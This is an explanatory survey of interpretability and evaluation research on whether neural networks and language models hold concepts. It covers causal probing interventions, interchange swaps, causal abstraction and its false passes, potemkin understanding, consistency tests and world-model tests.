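Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score an intervention on two properties. Completeness measures how fully it changes the concept it targets, and selectivity (a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's) measures how little it changes the others. Canby and colleagues measure both with separate "validation probes", which play no part in the intervention. A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a concept, for example 90% for "smooth" and 10% for "fuzzy".

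The scores compare two such sets of probabilities by their total variation distance, δ. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no overlap. When an intervention changes a concept to a new value, the probe should afterwards give that value a probability of 1:

completeness = 1 − δ(after, new value)

When an intervention removes a concept, the probe should give all k possible values the same probability. The formula for removal includes a factor that stretches the score to run from 0 to 1:

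completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(after, equal probabilities)

For any other concept, the probabilities should stay as they were. Here m is the largest distance possible from the starting probabilities:

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / m

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low whenever either of them is low:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

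Suppose someone removes layout from the representation of a "dax", and the validation probe then gives 60% for "horizontal" and 20% each for "vertical" and "ring". Perfect removal would give a third for each. The distance from that is 0.267, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 0.4, so completeness is 0.6. The probe for stroke has also moved, from 90% "smooth" to 72%. That distance is 0.18, and dividing by m, which is 0.9, gives 0.2, so selectivity is 0.8. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, about 0.69. An intervention that did nothing would have perfect selectivity, but its completeness and reliability would be 0.

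### Removing a value or replacing it

Canby and colleagues tested six intervention methods on BERT, a twelve-layer language model, as it chose between two forms of a verb. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the right form is "locks", because "boy" is singular, even though the nearer noun, "keys", is plural. The interventions targeted the number of the subject, and selectivity concerned the number of the nearer noun. They used 40% of the sentences, which came from Wikipedia, to train the probes behind the interventions, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the rest for testing. They balanced the validation probes' training data so that the number of one noun gave no clue to the number of the other. In the last layer, the validation probes were right 99.4% of the time about the subject and 88.4% of the time about the nearer noun.

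Two of the methods remove a concept: the iterative nullspace projection that Lovering and Pavlick used, and RLACE, which searches for the directions whose removal does most to defeat a linear classifier. The other four replace "singular" with "plural" or the reverse. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as nullspace projection, but moves the representation to the other side of each classifier's boundary. The remaining three, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, train a small nonlinear probe and adjust the representation until that probe reports the desired value. With each method at its most reliable setting, the scores in the last layer were:

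| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replacement, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | replacement, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | replacement, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| nullspace projection | removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

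No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. With every method, stronger settings changed the target concept more fully but did more damage to the other concept.

AlterRep and nullspace projection make the most informative comparison because they share their classifiers. The classifiers cannot be the main problem, because replacing the value with them was complete even though removing it was not. BERT originally chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time, and at most settings AlterRep reversed its choice almost every time. Replacement allows a sharper test because it should produce a particular wrong answer, whereas even perfect removal could only reduce accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing.

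Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is removal itself. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, which the network has a representation for, but no ordinary sentence has a subject without grammatical number. After a removal, both the validation probes and the rest of the network therefore receive a list of numbers unlike any they were trained on. In the earlier example with two numbers per picture, removing layout turned (1, 7), the representation of horizontal ovals, into (−3, 4), which none of the four pictures produces.

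Completeness can be low because information about the concept remains, or because the validation probe gives a confident but arbitrary output for an unfamiliar representation. If the probe assigned 95% probability to "singular" for every sentence after a removal, its output would no longer distinguish singular from plural, yet completeness would be only 0.1.

However, an arbitrary response of this kind cannot explain Lovering and Pavlick's result. Their name classifier still got layout right far more often than chance, so some information about layout must have survived the removal. One round may have been too few, since nullspace projection worked best in BERT's last layer when it removed eight directions, for a concept with only two values. But further rounds damaged the other concepts, which is the same trade-off between completeness and selectivity.

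A failed removal test is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a concept. How weak may vary, since Canby and colleagues studied one older model, BERT, and one grammatical task, with two concepts of two values each. They chose BERT because researchers already understood it well, and their scores would apply equally to larger models.

### Copying layout from one picture to another

A swap is a replacement in which the new value comes from a second input. To test whether a network uses layout when it names a "dax", a researcher could proceed as follows:

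1. Run the network on a picture of a "dax", which shows smooth horizontal ovals, and record the representation.
2. Do the same with a picture of fuzzy vertical rectangles.
3. Overwrite the part of the first representation that supposedly carries layout with the same part of the second.
4. Let the rest of the network choose a name.

The symbolic system predicts the result. Its record for the first picture is (horizontal, oval, smooth), and changing the layout slot gives (vertical, oval, smooth). The network should therefore output the name for smooth vertical ovals. Neither picture has that name, so the network cannot pass just because the swap copied a finished answer. The wrong answers are informative too:

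| Answer after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "dax" | the copied part does not affect the name |
| the name for fuzzy vertical rectangles | the copied part carries the whole name |
| the name for fuzzy vertical ovals | the copied part carries stroke as well as layout |

If a single direction w carries layout, step 3 amounts to

z' = z₁ − (w·z₁)w + (w·z₂)w

where z₁ and z₂ are the two representations. In the example with two numbers per picture, w is (0.8, 0.6), horizontal ovals are (1, 7) with a score of 5, and vertical rectangles are (−1, −7) with a score of −5. The swap gives (1, 7) − 5w − 5w = (−7, 1). That is exactly the representation of vertical ovals, so the rest of the network receives something familiar.

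Real representations are less tidy, and a swap can also be incomplete or damage other concepts. Huang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, RAVEL, evaluates methods for swapping concepts in language models. Canby and colleagues call it broadly analogous to their own framework. One difference is that swapping methods learn from minimal pairs, which are not always available, whereas the methods tested on BERT need only labelled examples.

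### Finding the part to copy

Swaps do not show us where to intervene. If a network stores two copies of shape, as in the earlier example, swapping the copy that only the probe reads will leave the name unchanged. One remedy is to look for the part to swap by its effect on the output. That requires a symbolic model that predicts the effect, and a translation between the model's variables and the network's numbers.

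This is the approach of causal abstraction, the theory behind the definition of implementation that Geiger and colleagues propose. They illustrate it with a small network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It decides whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. Two of its units compare the first pair of inputs:

h₁ = f(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = f(x₂ − x₁)

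where f turns negative numbers into zero. When the inputs match, both units are 0. When they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. Neither unit alone stands for "match", since h₁ is also 0 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, but the two units are equal exactly when the inputs match. "Are h₁ and h₂ equal?" is therefore the translation.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the two answers disagree. If someone copies in h₁ and h₂ from a run in which the first two inputs were 1 and 0, neither pair matches, so the answers agree and the network's output changes, as the symbolic model predicts.

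In larger networks, researchers usually have to learn the translation. The standard method is distributed alignment search, described in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). A reversible map, φ, turns a representation into a new list of numbers, some of which the researcher has assigned to a variable such as layout. A swap translates both representations with φ, copies the layout numbers from one list to the other, and translates the result back so that the network can finish its computation. Training adjusts φ so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the symbolic model's as often as possible. The score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps after which the outputs match.

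In the original version of the method, φ can only rotate the representation, so it can find a concept along any direction but can do little computing of its own. It should find both copies of shape if both affect the name. But the researcher trains φ on the outputs they hope to see, so a false pass is possible.

### Symbol-like variables in a language model

Some swaps need no learned map. For example, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) copied the complete outputs of attention heads in Llama3-70B. The model's task was to complete patterns made of arbitrary words. Each prompt gave two examples that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and then an unfinished third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time.

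To separate a word's role in the pattern from the word itself, they built pairs of prompts like this one (the words here are invented):

| Pattern | Examples | Unfinished | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup tree cup, lamp sock lamp | bird shoe | bird |
| ABB | tree cup cup, sock lamp lamp | shoe bird | bird |

The last word of each example is the same in both prompts, but plays role A in the first and role B in the second. If a head's output at "cup" carries the role, copying it from the second prompt into the first should push the model towards role B, and so towards "shoe". That answer is wrong for both original prompts, as with the swap of layout into a "dax". For each head, Yang and colleagues measured how far the swap moved the model's preference from "bird" to "shoe".

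The heads with large effects formed three groups. Heads in early layers turn words into roles, based on which words in the example match. Heads in middle layers work out which role comes next, and heads in later layers find the word that fills that role. Yang and colleagues then switched off the heads with the largest effects, one after another, on a separate set of prompts. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the lowest-effect heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's heads to produce the same drop.

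These heads come closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement than a successful probe does, because changing the role changes the answer in the way a symbolic rule predicts. But the roles are not perfect symbols, because the early and middle heads' outputs were more alike when the same word filled a role, so they still carried some information about the word. Yang and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

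### When the map does the work

Philosophers discussed a version of the false-pass problem long before anyone could run these experiments. According to early accounts, a physical system runs a program if one can map its states to the program's so that the two change in step. As Geiger and colleagues recount, "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this standard was too easy to meet. Causal abstraction is stricter because the match must also hold when someone intervenes.

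Sutter and colleagues proved that even this is not enough if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Their theorem states that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different representations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some representation leads to each possible output.
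4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The proof constructs a map that computes the algorithm's answer itself. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for layout. Since every picture has its own representation, the map can give each picture a unique code number. It writes this code in the place reserved for layout and again in a spare place. After a swap, the layout place identifies the second picture and the spare place identifies the first, which is enough to determine the algorithm's answer. The map then translates the pair of codes back into a representation that makes the network give this answer. Such a representation exists by assumption 3, and there are always enough unused ones because the inputs are countable while the possible lists of numbers are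 uncountable.

The network contributes almost nothing here except the ability to produce each name. The construction is like the trick of passing `is_token_of_type` by using a complete image-recognition program as the detector.

Most of the assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to output certain words. The main limitation is that the theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

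Their experiments suggest that training can find maps nearly as misleading. They trained a small network on a harder version of the matching task, in which each of the four inputs is a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the fit to the symbolic algorithm was considerably worse in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map still reached a fit of more than 80% in an untrained network with random weights.

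They also used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this. But with nonlinear maps, a simple algorithm for the task matched models of every size, and matched models with random weights perfectly. A model with random weights does not use the order of the names to choose an answer, so the match must have come from the map.

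### Simple maps and new inputs

One response is to allow only linear maps, since the theorem does not hold for them. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start, so a more flexible map may create a concept that the network lacks. Sutter and colleagues find this contrast suggestive but cannot justify the restriction in general. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned some of the task. A linear map may also miss a concept that the network uses, since there is evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, such as the days of the week, which one language model arranges in a circle. In BERT, the nonlinear interventions were more reliable than the linear ones in most layers.

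Linear maps can also produce false passes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. Its example is an imagined language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, with one extra unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. Nothing else in the model reads this unit, so it cannot affect any answer.

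Suppose the unit is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model's number for singular or plural is −0.5 or 0.5. The two subjects are then:

man = (−1, −0.5) and woman = (1, −0.5)

A linear map can use the direction halfway between the two, w = (0.71, 0.71). Swapping along w from "woman" into "man" adds 1 to both numbers for "man", which gives (0, 0.5). The second number is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model has no rule that makes verbs plural for women, but this swap makes it look as though it does.

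We can detect the mistake here from the model's ordinary answers, because the unaltered model still writes "The woman next to the counter is". This check fails when the supposed rule and the real one give the same answers. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found such "parasite features" in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

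Testing on new kinds of input catches some false passes. Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained the nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with different names. A map that had found a real variable for name order should have worked with any names. Ordinary held-out examples did not reveal this failure, since the earlier high scores also came from sentences the map had not seen in training. For pictures such as "dax", the equivalent would be to train the map on some of the 18 classes and test it on the others, as Lovering and Pavlick did with their probes.

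It also helps to apply the same simple tool to several networks. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the ABA and ABB patterns. They computed a model's average representation of the third word for each pattern, subtracted one average and added the other:

z' = z − average for A + average for B

The flip rate is how often the model then switched to the answer that the opposite pattern would require. This tool has very little capacity to create a variable that the model lacks. The flip rate was 98% in models trained on data where any word could play either role, but close to 0% in models trained on data where each word always played the same role. The latter still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, which they could do by memorising which words were A and which were B.

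Li and Webb also tested behaviour directly by reversing the words' roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test if each word had kept one role throughout training. Models with a larger vocabulary passed even then. The flip rate also depended on how many patterns the models were trained on. With 100 words, it was 5% for two patterns and 95% for ten.

The network's design mattered much less than its training data. Li and Webb changed three features of the transformer that might have favoured symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, showed the same dependence on training data.

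A low flip rate is harder to interpret. The models with 100 words and two patterns had a flip rate of only 5% but answered new questions correctly if words had changed roles in training. Li and Webb conclude that these models had learned a solution that generalised without using symbols. They also report that the flip rate rose sharply when training continued for much longer. But their swap changed only one position in the prompt, so it could have missed a role that the model stored elsewhere.

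## What do answers alone show about concepts in language models?

Outsiders can rarely look inside the most capable language models, let alone swap or remove parts of them, so researchers often have to judge these models by their answers to questions. Teachers judge students the same way, and exams work reasonably well even though teachers can't look inside a student's head. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why exams work for people and whether the same reasoning applies to models.

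### Why a few questions can be enough for people

They answer that people misunderstand any given concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the right pattern is 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake with every haiku. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can choose questions that reveal them.

To state this exactly, let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

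f: X → {0, 1}

that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, for which the following holds:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets every question in S right must therefore have the correct interpretation, and the examiner can skip the rest of X.

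An invented example shows how this can fail for a model:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | valid | invalid | invalid |
| person who expects 5-8-5 | invalid | valid | invalid |
| person who accepts any three short lines | valid | valid | valid |
| model | valid | invalid | valid |

If people only ever have the interpretations in the first three rows, the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. The model also rejects it, but wrongly accepts the 4-6-4 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages.

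They conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if models have the same possible interpretations as people. (It would be enough for models' possible interpretations to be a subset of people's.) Without that assumption, a high exam score still predicts a high score on more questions of the same kind, but it does not guarantee that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

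### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then set three kinds of task:

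- classifying, in which the model decides whether something is an example of the concept;
- generating, in which it produces an example that meets certain constraints;
- editing, in which it changes or completes something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said the word didn't rhyme.

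The results for all seven models were:

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% | 23.5–33% |
| generating | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |

The reported rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. Someone who guesses gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 the rate for guessing. They did not double the other two rates, so halving those too would wrongly turn 40% into 20%.

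The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. A more lasting problem is that no people did the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions and standard problems without being able to use the concept, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this, saying that one might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times.

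They therefore simulated larger keystones, consisting of the definition and several correct classifications, and found that passing these predicted later success only slightly better. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would do that only 35% of the time.

The paper responds to the worry that the tasks were too hard by giving examples of mistakes that, it argues, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of these examples, including the rhyme, are persuasive, but the overall rates don't show whether the gap between defining and using a concept is larger in these models than in people. The labels for psychological biases are also debatable, because they came from experts' judgements of 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

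### Models that contradict themselves

A wrong answer may come from a mistaken but stable concept, such as that of a haiku as a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or from having no stable concept. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. This test needs no answer key because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

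They doubled these scores as well. Without the doubling, nine models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, contradicted itself only 2% of the time, although it got 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. An unstable concept therefore probably didn't cause most of its errors. It may have had stable misconceptions or trouble with the constraints that the tasks added.

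A second automatic test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions for each, gave both a correct and a slightly wrong answer to them, and then graded those answers. The grade was unexpected in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also approve an answer that is wrong. It is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade reflects a misunderstood concept, but a slip in arithmetic or a "wrong" answer that happened to be right could also produce one.

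### Consistency between a question and its opposite

A simple way to check whether answers fit together is to pair each question with its negation. Suppose that a test asks "Is Prescot west of Todmorden?" and also "Is Prescot east of Todmorden?", and that half of all its questions have the answer "yes". A model that always says "yes" gets 50% of them right, but never gets both questions in a pair right. The usual measure is

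consistency = share of pairs in which both answers are correct

If a model's accuracy is a, its consistency can be anywhere between 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and a. At 75% accuracy, it lies between 50% and 75%. If the two answers are independent, consistency is a², so a model that flips a coin for every question scores 25%. The measure requires the answers to be correct as well as compatible, so a model that always mixed up east and west would score zero even though its misconception was perfectly stable.

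In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) used this measure in a study inspired by Lovering and Pavlick's tests. They examined direction (such as "north"), distance ("close" and "far") and topology ("within" and "borders"). They generated about 1.8 million yes-or-no questions and 115,000 multiple-choice questions from maps of 506 wards (local electoral areas) in the UK's metropolitan districts. They tested eight openly available models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

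Here are the yes-or-no results for three of the models, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Consistency, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Consistency, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 25.7% | 61.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 10.8% | 62.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 0.3% | 56.1% | 30.7% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B behaved almost exactly like a model that always gives the same answer. Its two scores imply that it got exactly one question right in nearly 98% of pairs, so it answered both questions in those pairs the same way. Its accuracy alone would have looked like guessing.

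Radouane and colleagues call explicit reasoning largely ineffective, but their figures are more mixed. Reasoning raised the consistency of all eight models on yes-or-no questions and lowered it for all eight on multiple-choice questions, where Llama's fell from 48.7% to 16.6%. Even the improved yes-or-no scores are unimpressive. Qwen3-8B scored 41%, while independent answers at its accuracy of 62.3% would give a consistency of 39%. Reasoning had mostly removed its tendency to give the same answer twice, but did little to connect its answer about "west" with its answer about "east".

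Part of the inconsistency on distance comes from the answer key. Radouane and colleagues counted two wards as close if they were no more than 47.76 km apart, but did not tell the models this cut-off. Many people in a British city would call a place 40 km away far. A model that agreed would answer "no" to "close" and "yes" to "far", and both answers would count as errors even though they are consistent with each other. Radouane and colleagues also estimated each model's own cut-off from its answers. One Mistral model switched from "close" to "far" at about 21 km, and using that cut-off in the answer key raised both its accuracy and its consistency on distance by 14.5 points, but no cut-off helped for Qwen3-1.7B.

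### Probes, composition and numbers

Radouane and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to tell from the model's representation of a question whether it was about direction, distance, topology or some combination of these. In the Llama and Qwen models, the probes were more than 99.9% accurate on ordinary test questions. They were about 76% accurate on questions about a region missing from their training, and 80–83% accurate on questions with new words, such as "east" and "west" after training on "north" and "south".

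These probes show less about concepts than Lovering and Pavlick's, because a probe can detect a word such as "north" in a question about direction, whereas no picture of a "dax" contains the word "horizontal". In the three Mistral models, the probes were only 53–58% accurate on ordinary test questions. Radouane and colleagues infer that these models have a limited capacity for abstraction. But the relevant word was in the question, so the probes may instead have fitted the models' representations badly.

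For composition, they asked questions such as whether one ward is both far from another and west of it. They compared the representation of the whole question with the sum of the representations of its parts:

r(far and west) ≈ r(far) + r(west)

They then trained more probes to predict the right answer from a representation, and compared a probe's score for the whole question with the sum of its scores for the parts. On yes-or-no questions, the two scores had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.33 to 0.53 in the Mistral models. Some resemblance is inevitable, because the whole question and its parts share the names of the wards and most of their other words.

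Those probes chose the right answer about 81% of the time in the Llama and Qwen models, which themselves did little better than guessing. Some of the probes' accuracy could come from the wording of the questions rather than from knowledge that the models' answers didn't reflect. Radouane and colleagues built their questions from true facts and the negations of those facts, so the answer to a simple question with "not bordering" or "not within" is always "no", which a probe could learn without any knowledge of geography.

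In the last test, the question included the coordinates of both wards, the distance and direction between them, and the definition of "close". To answer a question about distance, a model only had to compare two numbers. But yes-or-no accuracy mostly stayed around 50%, and no model gained more than about 2 points of accuracy on average. The best result on distance was Qwen3-8B's 66.7% on multiple-choice questions with three options, with a consistency of 44.7%. These models did not reliably connect "close" with a number even when given the definition. The study has no counterpart to `is_causal`, since Radouane and colleagues did not alter any representations. It covers only linear probes and two regions, the UK and, for distance, the United States.

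### Repeats and variants in current models

Current frontier models are far more accurate on simple questions than earlier ones, but it remains to be seen whether they are right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and within a family the names, order or picture change but the task stays the same.

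Each model answered each question six times. If it was right c times, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Kelly and colleagues multiplied this figure across the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers are right. The measure is severe. If a model gets one question right five times out of six and the other three every time, its accuracy on the family is 23 out of 24, or 96%. Its score for getting all 16 right is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

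Some of the results were:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Each of them could answer at least one question in every family.

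A model that lacked a concept required by a family of four questions should tend to fail all four, but the models rarely did. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had just one failed question. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the stricter measure, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were independent. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these questions, the cause is seldom a lack of the underlying ability.

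Different models often failed the same question, so the failures were not random slips. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with only 11 wrong answers to the other three variants combined. Something about that variant's picture or wording must have caused the errors.

About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Lovering and Pavlick distinguish concepts from perception, so by their account a model that miscounts overlapping keys may still have the concepts "key" and "three". Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-answer score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Another 8% of wrong answers look more like potemkins. In these,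 a model gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle although a key detail was different, or accepted a false premise.

Unlike Mancoridis and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues had people answer some of the same questions. Four people answered 136 questions, one from each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is below the top models' single-try scores. All four were right on only 86 of the questions. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score for getting all 16 right.

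The human answers give some evidence about whether models make mistakes as people do. In the larger set of questions from which Kelly and colleagues chose the final ones, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did some of their worst work on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. This compares difficulty, not interpretations, but it suggests that an exam built around people's typical mistakes could miss those of a model. The questions are not a fair sample of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had got wrong.

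### Different histories, same state

Some tests of answers alone do say something about a model's internal states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, start from situations with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A taxi in Manhattan is at one intersection at a time, and the streets determine where it can go next. Two taxis that reach the same intersection by different routes, with the same destination, have exactly the same legal routes ahead of them. A model that has the concept of that intersection should treat the two routes as having led to one place:

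if state(h₁) = state(h₂), then L(h₁) = L(h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are histories, in this case lists of turns, and L(h) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after h. In practice, a continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above 1%.

A network that is in exactly the same internal state after both routes must accept the same continuations. If it accepts different ones, a tester can conclude, without inspecting its internals, that some trace of the route remains in its state and affects its answers.

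Checking only whether the next move is legal would be a much weaker test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

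That program would pass the same-state test because it accepts every continuation after every history. Vafa and colleagues therefore add a second test, which requires that histories leading to different states differ in at least one accepted continuation. The random program fails this test completely. The two tests resemble `is_token_of_type` and `is_modular`, where the second also rules out a trivial way of passing the first.

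To try the tests, they trained transformers on lists of turns through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections on their map. Each list began with a start and a destination. Some models learned from shortest routes, others from routes that were shortest under varying traffic conditions, and others from random walks:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same-state score | Share of real differences found |
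|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% |
| shortest with varying traffic | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% |
| random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 100% |

A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' representations more than 90% of the time. All three models therefore met the usual standards for having learned the map, but they differed in how well they handled forced detours. With 10% of its turns replaced by random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its journeys legally, down from 99%. The model trained on random walks still completed 74% legally with 75% of its turns replaced.

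Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models of the time on puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its same-state score was 21%, and the highest same-state score of any model was 53%.

Low scores make a model look worse than it is, because one rejected continuation is enough to fail a pair of histories. A model with a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each continuation passes only 55% of pairs when each pair is tested with 30 continuations.

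Chen and Glasserman (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, found the same pattern with a simulated limit order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. Their small book had 756 possible states, and the next event depended only on the current state. Transformers trained on these events produced valid sequences 95–99% of the time, but their same-state scores were only 42–61%. A simple table of how often each event followed each state scored 99.9%. Unlike the transformers, the table was given the true state, but its success shows that the training data contained what the models needed.

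Chen and Glasserman also compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the next event, so that one slip could not decide the result. In one example, two histories led to the same order book, but the model gave a particular offer to buy a probability of 27.8% after one and 0.2% after the other. A trader using this model would see patterns where there were none. In larger order books, with 8,281 and 41,553 states, the same-state scores of models trained on random sequences fell to between 23% and 34%.

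In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate internal map in the taxi model trained on random walks. They computed the average representation of each intersection and identified the taxi's position by the nearest average. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. The result counts against the natural conclusion that such models have no proper concept of a state.

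They then tested whether the model used these representations. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the representation of its actual intersection and added that of another intersection, from which the destination was also one move away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection. Adding a random intersection's representation worked only 8% of the time.

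Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the same-state test. The model had represented the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The failures came later, as the model followed the continuations. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions. On long journeys with the destination still far away, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection grew weak and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 98% to 17%. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the model's usual score from 52% to 69%.

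Chen and Glasserman's models trained on random sequences also did well on a probe for the state of the order book. These models too might therefore have failed because they used a good representation weakly or unreliably, but nobody can tell from their answers whether that is the reason.

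## Can a network pass every test and still lack the concept?

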